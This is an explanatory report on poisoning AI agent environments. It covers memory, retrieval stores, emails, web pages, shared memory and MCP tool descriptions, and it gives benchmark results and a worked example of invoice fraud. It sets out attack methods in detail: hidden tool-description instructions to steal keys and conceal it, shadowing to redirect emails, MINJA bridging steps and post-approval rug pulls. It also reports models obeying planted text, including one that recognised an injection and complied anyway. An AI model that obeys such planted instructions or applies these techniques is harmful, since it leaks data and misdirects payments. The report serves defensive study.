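# Data poisoning of AI agent environments: how malicious content gets in, how long it survives and how quickly it is found

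## What is an agent environment, and what does it mean to poison it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps. The model reads a request, picks a tool (such as a search, a database query or an email function), reads the result and picks the next step. The agent environment is everything a deployed agent reads or calls apart from the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Environment poisoning means placing false or malicious content in that environment so that the agent later acts on it. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, and often only needs to be able to write one thing that the agent will read.

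### What an invoice agent reads

Incident responders at Microsoft describe a plausible target. A finance team builds an assistant in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents, to help analysts with supplier invoices. The team connects it to three tools: a server with the master list of approved vendors, an Outlook connector for correspondence, and an outside company's server that checks bank details against a reference database. The two servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling external tools. A service owner approves the outside server for production without a separate security review.

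Give the same assistant a document search and a memory, and its reading matter looks like this.

| Part of the environment | In the invoice agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "Which paper invoices are due this week?" | The analyst |
| Emails and attachments | Invoices, reminders, notices of new bank details | Anyone who can write to the mailbox |
| Retrieval store: an indexed collection of documents from which a search fetches passages | Contracts, payment policy, old correspondence | Anyone who can add or edit an indexed document |
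| Persistent memory: notes that the agent saves in one session and reads back in later ones | "This supplier wants payment on the 15th" | The agent, on the strength of whatever it has read |
| Instruction files: standing orders and settings | "Ask a manager before paying more than £10,000" | Administrators, and any program with write access to the file |
| Tool metadata: a tool's name, description and parameter definitions | The description of the bank-detail check | The tool's publisher, sometimes after approval |
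| Tool results and messages from other agents | "Account validated" | Whoever runs the tool or the other agent |

The analyst controls the first row and little else, and some of the other rows don't look like input. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post on the site of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, a Cisco researcher counts memory files, local configuration and hooks as part of the agent's "trusted operating environment". Hooks are scripts that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. A line in any of these three places can affect every later session, though people tend to think of them as conveniences.

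### Why the model cannot sort orders from data

The model receives all of this as text in a single context, which is the input it processes at one time. The developer's instructions, the analyst's question, the supplier's email and last month's notes are all part of the same sequence.

Ordinary software can keep data separate from instructions. For example, when a database receives a customer's name through a parameterised query, it won't run any part of the name as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. In his example, a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring assistant to approve him for interview. Developers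 can make such attacks less likely to succeed by marking passages as data or training the model to give their own instructions priority, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever prevent them entirely.

Tool metadata mixes data and instructions by design, because a tool's description exists to guide the model's behaviour. In Microsoft's scenario, an update to an outside company's server keeps the tool's name but adds hidden instructions to its description. The agent then sends a summary of thirty unpaid invoices along with a routine bank check.

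Separating instructions from data more cleanly would not stop attacks that plant false information. The sentence "Our new account number ends in 4471" contains no instruction, but a model that correctly treats it as data can still pay the wrong person.

### Two neighbouring attacks

Training-data poisoning happens earlier than environment poisoning and alters the model itself. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained the models on clean data to work as command-line agents. The trigger was a company's name in a file path. On 92.7% of test prompts containing it, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. Without the trigger, the command almost never appeared, and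 the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

Poisoned training data leaves the association in the model's weights, so every copy of the model carries it and nobody can remove it by deleting a line of text. Environment poisoning doesn't change the weights. A false note may well work on a replacement model too, but deleting the note and all its copies returns the original model to normal. An attack can also combine the two methods. Hu and colleagues tried a second trigger, a string too rare to occur naturally, which the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it. That version requires poisoning both the training data and the environment, and it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts.

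The distinction between poisoning an agent's training data and poisoning its environment may matter less as companies adapt agents through memory instead of further training. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) expects this change to move risks like those of fine-tuning from controlled training pipelines into running systems.

The other related attack is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content that the agent reads while doing a task for someone else. Many poisonings start as prompt injections, and the two differ in what remains when the session ends. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an email that falsely says the user prefers outgoing invoices to go to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may save the preference and apply it to every later invoice,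 long after the email has dropped out of its context. A poisoned web page or shared document falls between the two, because it is still there next time even though the agent has forgotten it.

"Environment poisoning" has narrower and broader meanings. *Trojan Horse* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, uses the term only for retrieved documents and web pages, and lists memory poisoning and tool poisoning separately. The broader sense, which covers all three, is more useful for following a case from start to finish, because an agent can save content from an email to its memory, and that memory can then influence which tool it chooses.

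It is unclear how often any of this happens outside the laboratory. A head of threat intelligence quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* says that mainly security researchers have used memory poisoning so far. Microsoft reports that attackers used poisoned tool descriptions against a growing range of enterprise agents in 2026, but it doesn't name any affected organisation.

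### One false instruction, from entry to removal

In an invented example, the finance mailbox receives what looks like a normal invoice from a paper supplier on day 0. It includes a notice that the supplier has changed banks and that all future payments should go to a new account. An analyst asks the agent to log the invoice, and the poison enters when the agent reads the email.

At the end of the session, the memory system uses its old memory $M_{t-1}$ and the full record $\tau_t$ of the session, including tool results, to produce a new memory $M_t$. Yang and colleagues write this storage step as $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$. The function $U$ may extract facts, merge notes or rewrite them. Here it produces "Paper supplier: pay to account ending 4471", which omits the sender's address and any hint that nobody had verified the claim.

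Tests described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found this sort of loss, with stored notes sometimes stating a claim more confidently than the user had. Rewriting also makes the poison harder to find. When Yang and colleagues look for a planted instruction in memory, they have to check for exact copies, altered versions that keep the meaning, and fragments. A search for the attacker's own words would find only the exact copies.

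On day 6 an analyst asks about the supplier's delivery dates. The memory system uses the question to search its notes and adds what it finds to the request. Yang and colleagues write this retrieval step as $c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $M_{t-1}$ is the stored notes, $x_t$ is the request and $c_t$ is the retrieved notes. The search returns the account number along with everything else about the supplier, but this does no harm because the question has nothing to do with payment.

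Activation, the first time stored poison changes what the agent does, happens on day 14. The agent prepares a payment, fills in the new account and correctly reports that the details match its records. A clerk reads this and approves the transfer.

An attack can fail at storage, retrieval or activation, so it is useful to distinguish the three. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts a poisoning as successful only if it gets through writing, retrieval and use. Leaving out failed retrievals can roughly double an attack's apparent success rate. For InjecMEM, an attack that plants a memory in a single interaction, Lin and colleagues report a success rate of 76.6% when the search fetched the planted memory, but 35.6% for retrieval and success together.

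The clerk detects the poisoning on day 31, after the real supplier phones about an unpaid invoice. The clerk compares the account with the vendor master list, finds the note and deletes it.

But the agent had summarized its supplier notes on day 20, and the summary repeats the account number. On day 35 the agent prepares another payment to the same account. The case is contained only on day 36, when the team blocks the agent from making payments and disconnects its memory. Removal takes until day 40, while someone traces the remaining copies. Lin and colleagues list where such copies collect: raw dialogue logs, summaries, search indexes, "lessons" the agent has drawn from experience, and stores it shares with other agents.

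### Four clocks

| Clock | Runs from | Runs until | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector latency | A control receives one item | It returns a verdict | About 1 second |
| Dwell time | The poison enters | Someone or something detects it | 31 days |
| Containment time | Detection | The poison can no longer affect the agent's actions | 5 days |
| Exposure window | The poison enters | The poison can no longer affect the agent's actions | 31 + 5 = 36 days |

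None of these directly measures damage. The note did no harm during its first 14 days in memory, so a team that found it on day 13 would have had a long dwell time but no loss.

The one-second figure is realistic. Copilot Studio customers can connect an outside threat-detection system that approves or blocks each tool call before the agent makes it. The system must answer in less than 1,000 milliseconds, according to Microsoft's developer documentation, or the agent proceeds as if the call were allowed. The system receives the user's message, the tool's definition and the values the agent plans to pass to it, and may also receive recent chat and earlier tool results. On day 14, it would receive a request to pay an invoice, an ordinary payment tool and a well-formed account number. The format has no dedicated field for where a remembered fact came from. A detector could return "allow" in a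 fifth of a second, and the dwell time would keep increasing.

How quickly a scanner checks each item has almost no bearing on how soon it finds a poisoned one. Suppose a scanner takes one second per note, goes through the whole memory once a week, and has a one-in-five chance of recognising a particular poisoned note on each pass. On average it needs five passes, which amount to five seconds of work on that note spread over about a month. This estimate is optimistic because it treats each pass as an independent chance. A scanner that missed the note on day 0 will probably miss the same words every week after that, leaving the note undiscovered until someone phones about it.

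The term "dwell time" comes from ordinary network intrusions, where it means how long an attacker goes unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. These were not agent poisonings, and the figures shouldn't be applied to them, but dwell time can be hard to measure in both cases. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, while a standard policy keeps logs for 90, so the record of how they got in was gone by the time they were discovered. Similarly, when a poisoned memory note has no date or source, the team knows when it found the note but can only guess at the dwell time.

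Laboratory tests measure survival in yet another unit. Yang and colleagues plant one poisoned item, run further tasks, and count the share of those tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This measure, later-task reach, excludes the session in which the poison arrived. It can't be converted to days at a fixed rate, because twenty sessions could be a morning's work at a busy invoice desk or three months' work at a small firm.

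### The OWASP categories

Security teams often classify such cases using the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published on 9 December 2025 with more than 100 contributors. Three of its entries are most relevant here. ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, covers corrupted memories, retrieval stores and context; *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini assistant as its example. ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, covers agents that do harm with legitimate tools and valid permissions. ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covers outside tools, prompts and agents that introduce malicious logic at run time. A case can fall under more than one entry. Microsoft puts its altered bank-check tool under both ASI02 and ASI04, and the false supplier note would start under ASI06 and arguably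 end under ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, once the clerk had approved the payment. OWASP covers poisoned training data in a separate list for language-model applications. SC Media reports that the 2026 edition of that list keeps an entry for data and model poisoning.

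## How does poisoned data get into an agent's documents and memory?

The attacker in the invoice example needed only the finance team's email address, because the agent's memory system saved the emailed text. Most other routes are similar. Someone puts text where the agent will read it, and an ordinary feature of the agent saves it.

### What makes an agent save something

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four "write channels", which differ in what triggers a save to memory and what determines the wording of the saved text.

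The simplest way to poison an agent's memory is with an explicit command to remember something, which the agent saves as worded. Such commands should come from the user, but a sentence on a web page can have the same effect.

Many agents also have a policy in their system prompt (the developer's permanent instructions) on what to save, such as anything relevant or important. The model judges each piece of incoming content against this policy, so false information can be saved without containing any command if it looks worth keeping.

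The third channel is compaction, in which the agent condenses a session's history into memory when the session ends or the history exceeds a limit. The model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a false claim that appears several times in different words is likely to end up in memory.

The last channel exists only in agents that write their own procedures. After an unfamiliar task, such an agent may save the steps it took, including any that an attacker suggested, as a reusable "skill".

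Dash and colleagues trace these openings to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which give a vague policy for saving and don't distinguish trusted from untrusted sources in their instructions for compaction. The other five are in the surrounding software. It saves entries without checking them first, puts all sources in one context, lets outsiders influence when compaction happens by supplying long documents, and doesn't inspect new skills. Some agents also refine their skills with use and count every run without an error as confirmation, so a planted step can become more deeply embedded over time.

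Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 test cases to measure how much this matters. In each case, a user gives the agent an ordinary task whose material contains poison. A language model judge then checks the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If the instruction is there, the agent gets a related question in a new session, and the judge checks whether the answer follows the instruction. They tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. The "saved and followed" columns below multiply their two published rates to give the share of all attempts that succeeded at both steps.

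| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: saved and followed | Hermes: saved | Hermes: saved and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command to remember | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| A command that takes effect when the user says "yes" | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| A false claim, repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| A false fact that fits the saving policy | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
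| An invented record of a past success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| A bad step in a new skill | n/a | n/a | 58% | 36% |
| Average | 34% | 5% | 67% | 43% |

Hermes saved poisoned content about twice as often as OpenClaw but followed it about eight times as often. Most of that gap comes from how the two agents retrieve memory. Hermes copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned note is in the model's context from the start. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

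Some malicious commands take effect only after the user says yes. In one example, a document tells the agent to record an exemption from two-factor authentication if the user says yes. The agent summarises the document and asks the user a question, the user says yes, and the agent records the exemption. OpenClaw saved these conditional commands nearly four times as often as direct ones, perhaps because the user appears to have agreed.

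These rates come from a single model, and another might behave quite differently. In the email, Slack and web tasks, the agent received the poisoned text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of fetching it. A real agent may get no such label, so the benchmark could understate the risk on those routes.

### Web pages

Anyone who runs a website can write on its pages, and so can anyone the site allows to post a comment, job advert or product listing. The attacker doesn't need an account with the victim's organisation, but the agent has to visit the page.

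Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common such text is. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. After checking the matches, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections, 17.6% were in material contributed by third parties, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts.

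Many of these aren't attacks in the usual sense. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers, and thousands of others try to identify AI crawlers or keep them away from a site's content. In April 2026, Google reported on several editions of the same archive and also found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to deter AI agents. It counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but didn't say how many pages that was.

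Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found in 2026. The more serious ones include step-by-step instructions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment, a command to delete what looks like a backup directory, and a request for a secret API key (a password that programs use). The less serious ones include a request for a poem about corn and an instruction to put the word "cows" in every summary. Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but the post documents only the text on the pages and doesn't show any agent obeying it.

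Khodayari and colleagues tested directly whether models obey injected instructions, and found that they rarely did. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages containing injections. The highest rate of compliance was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept some of its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

The difference between plain text and structured pages matters because agents often read plain text. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a detailed hypothetical attack that nobody has reported seeing in practice. An attacker sets up a page of emergency travel advice and hides a paragraph near the bottom that names a fake company as the official provider for urgent bookings. A person looking at the page wouldn't see the paragraph, but the agent's browser tool downloads the whole page, and a separate program extracts all the text,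 visible and hidden. Nothing in the text the model receives marks the hidden paragraph as different from the rest. The agent saves the provider's name, and a month later it recommends the fake company to a user whose flight has been cancelled.

As Sewani describes them, all ten Forcepoint pages contain instructions for the agent to act on immediately, and none contains an instruction to remember anything. All three searches also relied on telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A page that just states a false account number or company policy contains no such phrase, so these counts are of very little use for estimating how common that kind of poison is.

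### "Summarize with AI" links

A link can open an AI assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using such links to plant recommendations. When a reader clicks a button labelled "Summarize with AI", the assistant opens with a request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Anyone who runs a website or sends email can use such a link, and the reader only has to click it.

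The click puts the attacker's text in the box where the user normally types, so the instruction to remember looks like the user's own. Dash and colleagues assume that attackers can't write in that box.

Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and several prompts promoted sources of health or financial advice. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a ready-made code package that adds the buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". The count probably misses many cases because it covers links in emails, while the buttons are mostly on web pages.

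Microsoft counted attempts but gives no figure for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed as a result. The method worked in Microsoft's demonstration, where a fictional website appeared among an assistant's saved memories after a click. But Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The study is good evidence that ordinary companies want to plant memories, but not of how often they succeed.

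### Emails, calendar invitations and tickets

Email addresses are generally meant to be shared, and a customer who opens a support ticket writes directly to the agent that handles it. Hidden text works in these messages as it does on web pages. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney reports a laboratory test in which instructions hidden in an email's formatting took over an unprotected summariser. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the user may not have to do anything.

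Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested how well attacks work using only emails and calendar invitations. They ran five existing memory systems with four models each, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent processed a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar events, then received a malicious message from one of 16 scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario five times. In one scenario, the message gives a false new email address for a colleague. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the agent sends the email to the attacker.

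The agents saved the poison in about 98% of cases, mostly because they are designed to process every incoming message and generally keep some record of it. Of these agents, only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite content before saving it, ever lost the poison. OpenClaw, which is more selective about what it keeps, saved about a third of the poison in Dash and colleagues' tests.

After an agent saves a poisoned note, its memory search still has to retrieve the note at the right moment. The attacker can guess what the user will later ask for, such as an email to a client, and write the message to resemble that request. Torres and colleagues used a public collection of old office emails to estimate how people phrase such requests. They didn't need to know how the victim's memory search worked, and they measured similarity with a different tool from the one inside the agents. With GPT-5.4-mini and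 DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the search retrieved the poisoned note about 94% of the time.

The average activation rate across all systems and models was about 60%. ExpeL had the lowest rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. ExpeL stores records of past attempts, which the model treats as examples, whereas the other systems mostly store statements that the model treats as facts.

For comparison, the researchers sent a standard injected instruction from AgentDojo, a security benchmark. It got into the agents' memory easily and about as often, but changed their later behaviour in no more than 16.7% of cases. Success depended on whether the saved text fitted a later request. In Torres and colleagues' scenarios, the user always made the request that the attacker had planned for, so an attacker who guesses wrong would succeed less than 60% of the time.

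### Shared documents

Any employee with access to a shared folder may be able to add poisoned data to a retrieval store, and so may strangers if the index takes in support tickets or uploaded PDFs. Research on this began in 2024 with PoisonedRAG, which covers poisoned document collections, and AgentPoison, which covers poisoned agent memories and knowledge bases.

The indexing program copies a document's text and makes it searchable whatever it contains, so no model has to judge the document worth storing. The attacker then only needs a search to return the poisoned passage, which is more likely if few other documents cover the same subject.

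Content from a poisoned document can also spread from the store into the agent's memory. In one example from Dash and colleagues, a network guide says that users must re-enter their passwords at an outside address to stay connected. The guide reads like an ordinary office procedure and gives the agent no orders. An agent with a broad saving policy may record it as company policy, and the note will remain even if someone later corrects the guide.

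### Tool results

People other than a tool's operator can often control what the tool returns. A file reader returns whatever is in the file, and a customer database returns whatever customers typed into their forms. An attacker can therefore deliver poisoned data through a legitimate tool without changing the tool's description, which is a separate attack route. The result enters the session's history, and compaction can then include it in the summary.

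Tool results are particularly risky for agents that write their own skills, because a poisoned skill gives the model a list of steps to carry out rather than just a fact to reason with. In another of Dash and colleagues' examples, Hermes reads a file that appears to be a log of someone setting up a data pipeline. One supposedly routine step in the log downloads the configuration from an outside address. Hermes may turn the log into a skill for setting up pipelines, and every later use of the skill will fetch the attacker's configuration.

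### Ordinary questions from another user

Some agents keep a single memory for all their users, so that a solution found for one person can help the next. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that any user of such an agent can poison this memory for the others just by asking questions, in an attack called MINJA.

One attack exploits the way some agents learn from examples. The agent stores each past question with the reasoning that answered it. When a new question arrives, the agent finds a fixed number of the most similar records and puts them before the question, so that the model can imitate the earlier reasoning. The attacker wants to store records in which the question is about patient A but the reasoning looks up patient B. Users can't write records themselves, so the attacker has to get the agent to produce them.

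The attacker starts with a normal question about patient A and adds a short explanation claiming that A's data are now stored under B. The agent repeats the claim as its first reasoning step, which Dong and colleagues call a bridging step, and then looks up B. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the explanation each time until it is gone. The agent keeps making the switch because its own earlier answers are now among the examples. The memory then contains a normal-looking question paired with reasoning that leads to the wrong patient. When a doctor asks about A, the search finds this record and the agent may return B's prescription.

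The agents in this design ask the user for feedback before deciding whether to keep a record. This step does not stop the attack, because the attacker is the user giving the feedback.

Dong and colleagues tried MINJA on three agents, which handled online shopping, medical records and general knowledge questions. On average, 98.2% of attempts to inject a record succeeded, and the agent followed the malicious reasoning 76.8% of the time.

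Researchers disagree about how realistic this attack is. Dong and colleagues stress that their attacker needs far less access than AgentPoison's, which can write directly to the memory. Torres and colleagues still call such attackers impractical, because talking to someone's personal assistant would require that person's login. Dash and colleagues leave shared memory out of their study. Torres and colleagues' objection makes sense for a private assistant, but every member of staff can question a hospital's records agent, so one dishonest employee would be enough to carry out the attack.

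In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue that MINJA's published results come from idealised conditions in which the memory holds few genuine records. They summarise those results as over 95% for injection and over 70% for attack success on most datasets. They repeated the attack on a medical-records agent, using 50 variants of the added explanation. With an empty memory, the agent returned the wrong patient's data 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama-3.1-8B.

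When the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, the attack's success rate fell to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama. The reasons seem to differ. With GPT-4o-mini, the search mostly returned genuine records instead of poisoned ones. With Llama, nearly all the injections still succeeded, but the model followed the correct examples anyway. Increasing the number of poisoned questions from two to four made no significant difference.

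The effect of just six records is striking, but the test uses only one pair of patients, two small models, and a search that compares questions letter by letter instead of by meaning. The attack may also have been weaker than the original. In Sunil and colleagues' example, the shortened question still names both patients, whereas Dong and colleagues keep shortening theirs until it names only patient A. A stored question that mentions patient B is less similar to the doctor's question, so the search is less likely to retrieve it. An attacker could also choose a new patient, who has no genuine records to interfere with the attack.

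A memory full of genuine records isn't a reliable defence in general, either. Torres and colleagues' agents had a full week of them and still acted on the poison about 60% of the time. The kind of memory may explain the difference. When a memory holds worked examples, a few correct ones can outweigh a bad one. When it holds facts, a note that someone's address has changed doesn't have to compete with the old address, because it is worded as an update. ExpeL's lower rates fit this explanation, though nobody has tested it directly.

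### Messages from other agents

When several agents work together, each reads what the others write, so an attacker who reaches one may not need access to the rest. An agent can save another agent's message just as it would save a tool result. If the agents share a memory, all of them can read a single poisoned note.

There is less evidence about poisoning that spreads between agents than about the other routes. Sunil and colleagues mention one experiment in which malicious instructions spread through shared memory and another in which they spread through normal messages between agents. The invoice desk shows why this could be hard to spot. Suppose one agent reads the suppliers' emails and a second makes the payments. The first agent reports that the paper supplier has a new account, and the second saves the number. A filter that screens outside content before it reaches the payment agent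 would miss this message, because it came from the first agent.

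## How can a tool's description be poisoned, and which checks catch it?

A tool's publisher writes its description, and the agent's model reads it. A malicious publisher can therefore give the model instructions without sending an email or planting a web page. The agent rereads the description in every session where the tool is connected, so the poison persists even if the agent has no memory.

### How a description reaches the model

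MCP involves three programs. The host is the application that people use, such as a coding assistant. Inside it, a client manages the connection to a server, which offers the tools. A tool's description reaches the model in these steps:

1. Someone adds the server to the host's configuration, and the host may ask the user to approve it.
2. The client sends the server a request named `tools/list`.
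3. The server returns each tool's name, its description and a schema, which lists the parameters and can describe each one in words.
4. The host copies these definitions into the model's context.
5. The user asks for something, and the model uses the definitions to choose a tool and fill in its parameters.
6. The client sends a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the host adds to the context.

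The latest version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, removed an opening handshake that used to come before the second step, according to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tool descriptions still enter the context in the same way.

The user usually sees much less than the model does. A typical client shows the tool names, and sometimes the descriptions, in a single approval dialog. Rashidi (2026) points out in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that nothing in the protocol requires the dialog to match the text the model receives.

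The software between the server and the model doesn't check tool descriptions either. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of eleven popular frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. All eleven pass descriptions to the model without validation. None checks for embedded instructions, limits a description's length or compares it with the previously loaded version.

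### Four kinds of tool poisoning

The security company Invariant Labs published the first account, *MCP Security Notification*, on 1 April 2025. It covers three of the four kinds of poisoning below.

A description can be malicious from the start. Invariant Labs built a tool that adds two numbers and has an extra text parameter for a "sidenote". Its description contained instructions for the model to read a configuration file and a private login key, put their contents in the sidenote, and not mention this to the user. The coding assistant Cursor followed the instructions. Cursor showed the user a confirmation dialog for the call, but it hid most of the input, including the key.

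One tool's description can also steer the use of another, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server. The malicious server again offered a tool for adding numbers, but its description said that all emails had to go to a different address. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named the recipient. It did not have to call the adding tool to do this, so a log of tool calls would show only the trusted email tool.

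In a post-approval change, or rug pull, the server provides a harmless description until the user approves it, then replaces it with a malicious one. The model can't detect the change because it reads only the current version. The user is also unlikely to notice, since approval was the one time they were likely to look at the description.

In the fourth kind, the tool's description is accurate but its code is malicious. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways a trusted server can become malicious without any change to its interface. The publisher may add a backdoor to the code, redirect the server to another address, or start using a compromised version of a component. The postmark-mcp email server is a real example. The model behaves correctly throughout, because the only false information it receives is the implication that the tool does nothing beyond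 its description.

These kinds can overlap. For example, an attacker may add a shadowing instruction to a tool's description after the tool has been approved, and the poisoned tool may then never appear in the record of the agent's work.

### Microsoft's finance scenario

The invoice assistant described earlier comes from Microsoft's example of a change made after approval. The example appears to be hypothetical, since Microsoft calls it an "attack pattern" and names no victim. It has four phases.

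A developer adds a request for thirty unpaid invoices to the description of a tool that checks bank details, but leaves the short summary that people see unchanged. The new text looks like formatting guidance and presents the invoices as a requirement for detecting fraud.

The new description then goes live. Microsoft limits this step to configurations in which a changed description doesn't trigger renewed approval.

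In the third phase, an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoices, using the analyst's permission to read them, and attaches a summary to the bank check. The server replies that the details are valid and passes the invoices to the attacker, while the analyst sees a normal answer.

Each step looks legitimate on its own. The team has approved the tool, the analyst is allowed to read the invoices, and the data goes to a server on the approved list, so an alarm for unauthorised access would not go off. The combination of steps reveals the attack, because a bank check doesn't require thirty invoices.

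The attacker needed to change the description only because the server wouldn't normally receive those invoices. If the attacker had wanted only the supplier's bank details, which the server already received, the server's code could have saved them without any poisoned text.

### How often models obey

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of poisoned descriptions. It used 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, alongside malicious tools that language models helped write. The paper reports a total of 1,348 test cases, but its counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.

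For each case, the researchers put one poisoned tool in the model's instructions alongside a server's genuine tools, then gave the model an ordinary request. They counted the attack as successful if the model responded with a call to a genuine tool that would carry out the attacker's aim. The poisoned tool never had to run, so the benchmark mainly measures how well one tool's description can steer the use of other tools.

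Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The often-quoted figure of 72.8% is the highest rate, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The lowest was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off.

The most effective attacks, which succeeded in 46.7% of cases, kept the same tool but changed one of its parameters, such as an email's recipient. Attacks that got the model to make an unrelated call succeeded in 36.7% of cases when the user asked for the fake tool's supposed function, and in 26.7% when the description set a rule for some other activity. A changed parameter may be harder for a model to detect because the user did ask for that action.

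Wang and colleagues also took malicious commands from an older benchmark designed for tool results and put them in tool descriptions. Almost none worked. A command in a tool result is the last thing the model has read, but a description sits among many others, and a bare command doesn't specify when to apply it. Success against poisoned tool results may therefore be weak evidence that a defence works against poisoned descriptions.

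More capable models weren't safer. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3, from 14.0% to 41.8% in the smallest. Wang and colleagues think that better instruction-following makes a model easier to exploit. Even the model that refused most often did so outright in under 3% of cases.

That last finding is out of date for some models. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios, using the eleven frameworks and a direct connection to OpenAI's programming interface. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 223 explicit refusals in 530 runs, and the attack succeeded in only eight. The overall success rate was 22.9%, but the models differed enormously:

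| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The fall from 36.5% to 22.9% is not evidence of progress, because the two tests measure different things. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. MCPTox counts a harmful call that the model writes, while Shaikh and Montaruli require the agent to send it. Shaikh and Montaruli also use different scenarios, and most of their attacks try to steal a planted secret. Neither paper shows which of these differences explains the gap.

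Comparisons within the newer test are more informative, and they show that a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic's newer models do much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 does twice as badly as Mistral Large 2, which scored 21.6%.

Recognising an attack doesn't always stop it, either. In four of the ten runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

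Theft was not proven in most of this study's successful runs. The planted secret reached the researchers' test server in 255 of the 2,113 successful runs. In another 487, the server received a request without the secret. The study counted the other 1,371 as successes because the agent made a tool call or opened a protected file. Many of those calls went to a dummy tool that couldn't transmit anything, so the secret could not have reached the server.

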